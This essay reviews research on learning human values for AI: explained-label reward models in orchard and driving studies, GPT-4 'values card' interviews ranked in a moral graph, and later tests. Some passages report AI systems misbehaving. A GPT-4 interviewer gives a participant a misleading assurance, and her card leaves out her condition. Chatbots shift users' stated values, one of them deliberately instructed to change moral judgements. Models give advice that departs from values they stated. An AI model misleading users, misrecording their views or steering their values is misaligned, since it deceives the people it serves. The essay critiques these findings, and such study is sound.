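In their first study, people taught the system what it means to be respectful in a simulated orchard. Four agents each own a quarter of a small grid scattered with apples and garbage. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. The dialogue has five steps:

1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the blue agent into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical recording from each group, so the person sees a few varied examples.
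2. The person decides whether the agent acted respectfully in each example and explains why in one to three sentences.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. It might guess that the agent should stay in its own orchard, and ask whether stealing apples or helping with garbage matters too.
4. The person responds to these ideas, and can go back and explain the first examples again.
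5. The language model judges a fresh set of recordings. The person explains the one it is least sure about, and this repeats until the model is sure enough of the rest.

In the last step, the model's uncertainty about a recording is

1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|,

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The finished reward model is simply the language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It gives a recording 1 if it fits the person's definition and 0 if it doesn't.

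One participant, P1, judged respect only by whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. Suppose the blue agent enters a neighbour's orchard while the owner is away and takes an apple, and P1 labels this disrespectful. The label could mean that the agent shouldn't leave its own orchard, shouldn't take other agents' apples, or shouldn't go in when the owner is out. Only the first rule would forbid the agent to enter a neighbour's orchard while the owner is there, pick up some garbage and leave.

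Given only the label, a model might reasonably assign each answer a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty would be 1. With P1's explanation, it might assign 0.95 to "disrespectful" and 0.05 to "respectful", which lowers the uncertainty to 0.1. Another participant could have given the first recording the same label but thought it respectful to clear up a neighbour's garbage. For that person, the system should approve of the visit.

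### Thirty people, two kinds of case

Twenty-one people took part in the orchard study. Another nine used the system to teach a self-driving car with failed brakes when to stay on course and when to swerve. All were recruited at the University of Waterloo in Canada. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 cases. The researchers used 30 of these to train ordinary neural networks for comparison, and the other 20 to test every method.

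| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on driving |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with explained examples but no reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

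People meant very different things by respect. They used 12 features between them, including whether the agent picked up garbage before apples and whether a neighbour had trespassed first. Three people used seven features each, and only two people used the same set. Agreement between their labels was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This disagreement explains why a network trained on all 630 labels did no better than guessing.

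The driving labels scored 0.46 on the same scale, and pooling them worked well. Eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise casualties, and eight considered whether the pedestrians were obeying traffic rules. The earlier study of a swerving car recorded no such reasons from its two raters.

The dialogue needed only four examples per person for respect and six for driving, but in the driving study it took about 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 dilemmas took about 12. At that rate, 30 labels take about seven minutes, and a network trained on them was more accurate than the dialogue. However, that network received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, such as how many children were on each side, so somebody had already chosen the features that might matter. A network given pictures of the dilemmas instead was 67 per cent accurate after training on one person's 30 labels, about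 the same as the dialogue. Conversation seems most useful when people mean different things by a word and nobody knows beforehand which features they will care about.

### Which value is wiser?

One person's definition of respect is enough for a personal assistant, but a public chat model has to serve people who disagree. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman interviewed 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

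GPT-4 interviewed the participants. If someone offered a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card", with a title and a list of things to attend to when choosing, leaving out purely practical criteria. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the quiet reflects a value.

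This format separates values that share a name. One honesty card describes matching claims to the evidence, and another describes speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. Ines probably means something closer to the second. A reward model trained on her labels would have to infer which meaning she intends from many comparisons.

The researchers then asked participants which values were wiser. They call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with other things that matter. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people moving from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values and 100 arrows.

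In the parenting case, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser about motivation. They did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. A graph, unlike a single reward, can leave such a pair unranked, which partly addresses the objection that some goods have no common measure.

To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself has arrows pointing to it. In a simple version, each value starts with 0.15 points and passes on 85 per cent of its score, divided equally among the values judged wiser. Suppose participants in Ines's case judge "be gentle and truthful" wiser than "spare his feelings", and "help him decide with the facts" wiser still. The scores are

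spare his feelings: 0.15
be gentle and truthful: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28
help him decide with the facts: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39.

The last two values each have one arrow pointing to them, but the third scores higher because its arrow comes from a value that people had already judged an improvement.

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would bring out relevant experience without anyone having to choose experts. In sixty interviews, people mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

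89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value was placed fairly in the graph. The paper's appendix treats the second figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own. This overstates the result, because people can think their value was placed fairly and still disagree that another value is wiser.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) counts the moral graph among "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish values from slogans and bare preferences. The arrows can also represent a change of values like the one Ines went through. But participants judged invented characters, so an arrow is evidence of which changes people approve of, not of how anyone actually changed. The researchers suggest using real stories from users' conversations instead.

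### Reasons found afterwards

People often decide first and look for reasons later. Two of the nine participants in the driving study admitted to relying on intuition in hard cases, and one described going by "vibes". Blair and colleagues suggest that reflection can help people "justify, rationalize, and explain their intuitions". If a stated reason is only a rationalisation, a system trained on it learns how the person defends a choice, which may be a poor guide to what they will choose next.

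Researchers can check a stated reason by testing whether it predicts what the person does in new cases. Adding the reflections improved accuracy by 9 points for respect and 12 for driving, so the participants can't have been making everything up. However, people can start to follow a reason after inventing it. Someone who has just told the system that trespassing is disrespectful may label the next 50 recordings accordingly, to be consistent. Collecting a second set of labels a month later would show whether the person still followed the rule.

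It is harder to explain why 30 bare labels predicted the driving choices better than the dialogue did. The participants may have left out considerations that affected their choices, or the language model may have applied their reasons badly. The researchers could have asked other people to predict the labels from the same dialogues. If these people had done well, that would have meant the model had applied the reasons badly.

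Ines might tell a system that she kept quiet because Tom was under stress, when in fact she dreaded the conversation. Her two postponements would be evidence against her explanation, so a system should record what she did as well as the reasons she gave.

### Questions that shape the answers

In the example interview Klingefjord and colleagues published, a Christian participant began by saying that abortion was murder. After some questions about her faith, GPT-4 offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. GPT-4 assured her that her card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked again, but she refused. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and thanked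 her for submitting her value after she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians."

The card in the published transcript omits her condition. The assurance was also misleading, because the graph was meant to help shape a model for everyone. The interview was supposed to find out what she thought, and other participants were supposed to decide whether to drop her condition by judging her value against theirs. Many people would still be glad that the condition disappeared, since a public assistant should respect Muslims and Buddhists too.

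The stories about becoming wiser are leading questions too. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by writing some stories in the opposite direction. If participants also approved of moving from curiosity to discipline, their answers would reflect the storytelling more than their values. The finished graph contained only one small cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its start. That suggests participants judged consistently, but some of the consistency may come from GPT-4's stories.

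Even a conversation designed to be neutral can affect what people say they value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on real people's dilemmas and complete a values questionnaire. Some first talked a dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values, but people who had talked to one still gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, relative to their ties to others. The shift was about a third to a half of a standard deviation, and it had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI.

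A system that recorded people's values straight after such a chat would therefore have recorded a temporary shift. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values had shifted, so asking whether they liked or trusted it wouldn't have identified the people affected. Asking about their values again the next day would be more useful, but it wouldn't catch every influence. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

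The same concern applies to the orchard study. Several participants reported that the system's suggestions had changed or refined their idea of respect, and they labelled the test cases only after hearing those suggestions. For example, someone might never have thought about garbage until the system mentioned it, and then begun to count it as a matter of respect. The full dialogue would include this change, but the version without reflection would omit the discussion that caused it. Some of the dialogue's nine-point advantage may therefore come from the system predicting views it had helped to create.

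That isn't necessarily bad, because a good question can remind people of something they care about. To distinguish reminding from steering, the researchers could have also collected labels before the dialogue and varied the suggestions at random. If people ended up caring about whichever concern was suggested to them, such as garbage or trespassing, the suggestions would account for much of what they said they cared about.

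### Who is easy to hear

Explaining a value takes more time, confidence and skill with words than clicking on the better of two answers. One person might write a page about candour, while another who cares about it just as much might only say "you should just tell people". Blair and colleagues recruited all 30 participants in their studies at a university, and all were between 18 and 39, so the results provide little evidence about people who find this kind of conversation difficult.

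The values interviews were better in this respect. Questions about personal stories and admired people gave participants something concrete to talk about, and 97 per cent got a card. GPT-4 wrote all the cards, so a hesitant speaker's value could read as well as anyone else's. But the less someone says, the more GPT-4 has to fill in, and a person who struggled to express a value may also struggle to explain what is wrong with a fluent version of it. Even the Christian participant, who objected clearly and repeatedly, didn't get her condition added to the card.

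### Can it use the reasons it repeats?

A system can repeat Ines's reasons by copying her words. For Hills, understanding why an act is right also requires drawing the right conclusion in a similar case with different details. Blair and colleagues' studies tested something like this with 20 new cases, and the system did only moderately well, scoring 68 and 65 per cent. The new cases also came from the same orchard and the same kind of driving dilemma. The language models in the studies are now several generations old, so a current one might do better with the same dialogues. The researchers didn't train any agents on the learned rewards.

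Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether values carry over to new situations by asking people rather than a model. They showed participants cards from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in the one they had chosen. Participants picked cards from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from the others 38.3 per cent of the time. So the cards weren't tied to the scenario they came from, though the researchers had selected them for similarity to each participant's own value. The only evidence that a model given a card would act on it correctly is a demonstration in which GPT-4 used the cards to advise one of the researchers, who was playing the parent of a boy who refused his medication.

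The month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues came closer to testing this, because the model had to answer new questions as each participant would. Participants rated its chat-based answers 77 on average, on a scale from 0 (not like me at all) to 100 (very much like me). They rated generic answers 51, so some of what looked like understanding was just agreement with answers that would suit most people. One participant noticed that on subjects he had never discussed, the model assumed he ranked technology and mathematics highest. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers to the one the model had inferred from their chats.

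Models may also fail to act on values they can state. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has a model rate which of ten basic values it should encourage in someone asking for advice, then write the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. It found that the advice can still depart from the stated values even when the model reasons first.

A fair test would use a case that Ines has never discussed, such as a colleague who is about to move abroad for a job that Ines has heard will be cut. She should write down her own verdict and reasons before she sees the system's. Otherwise, a fluent answer that uses her own words might persuade her that she had thought the same all along.
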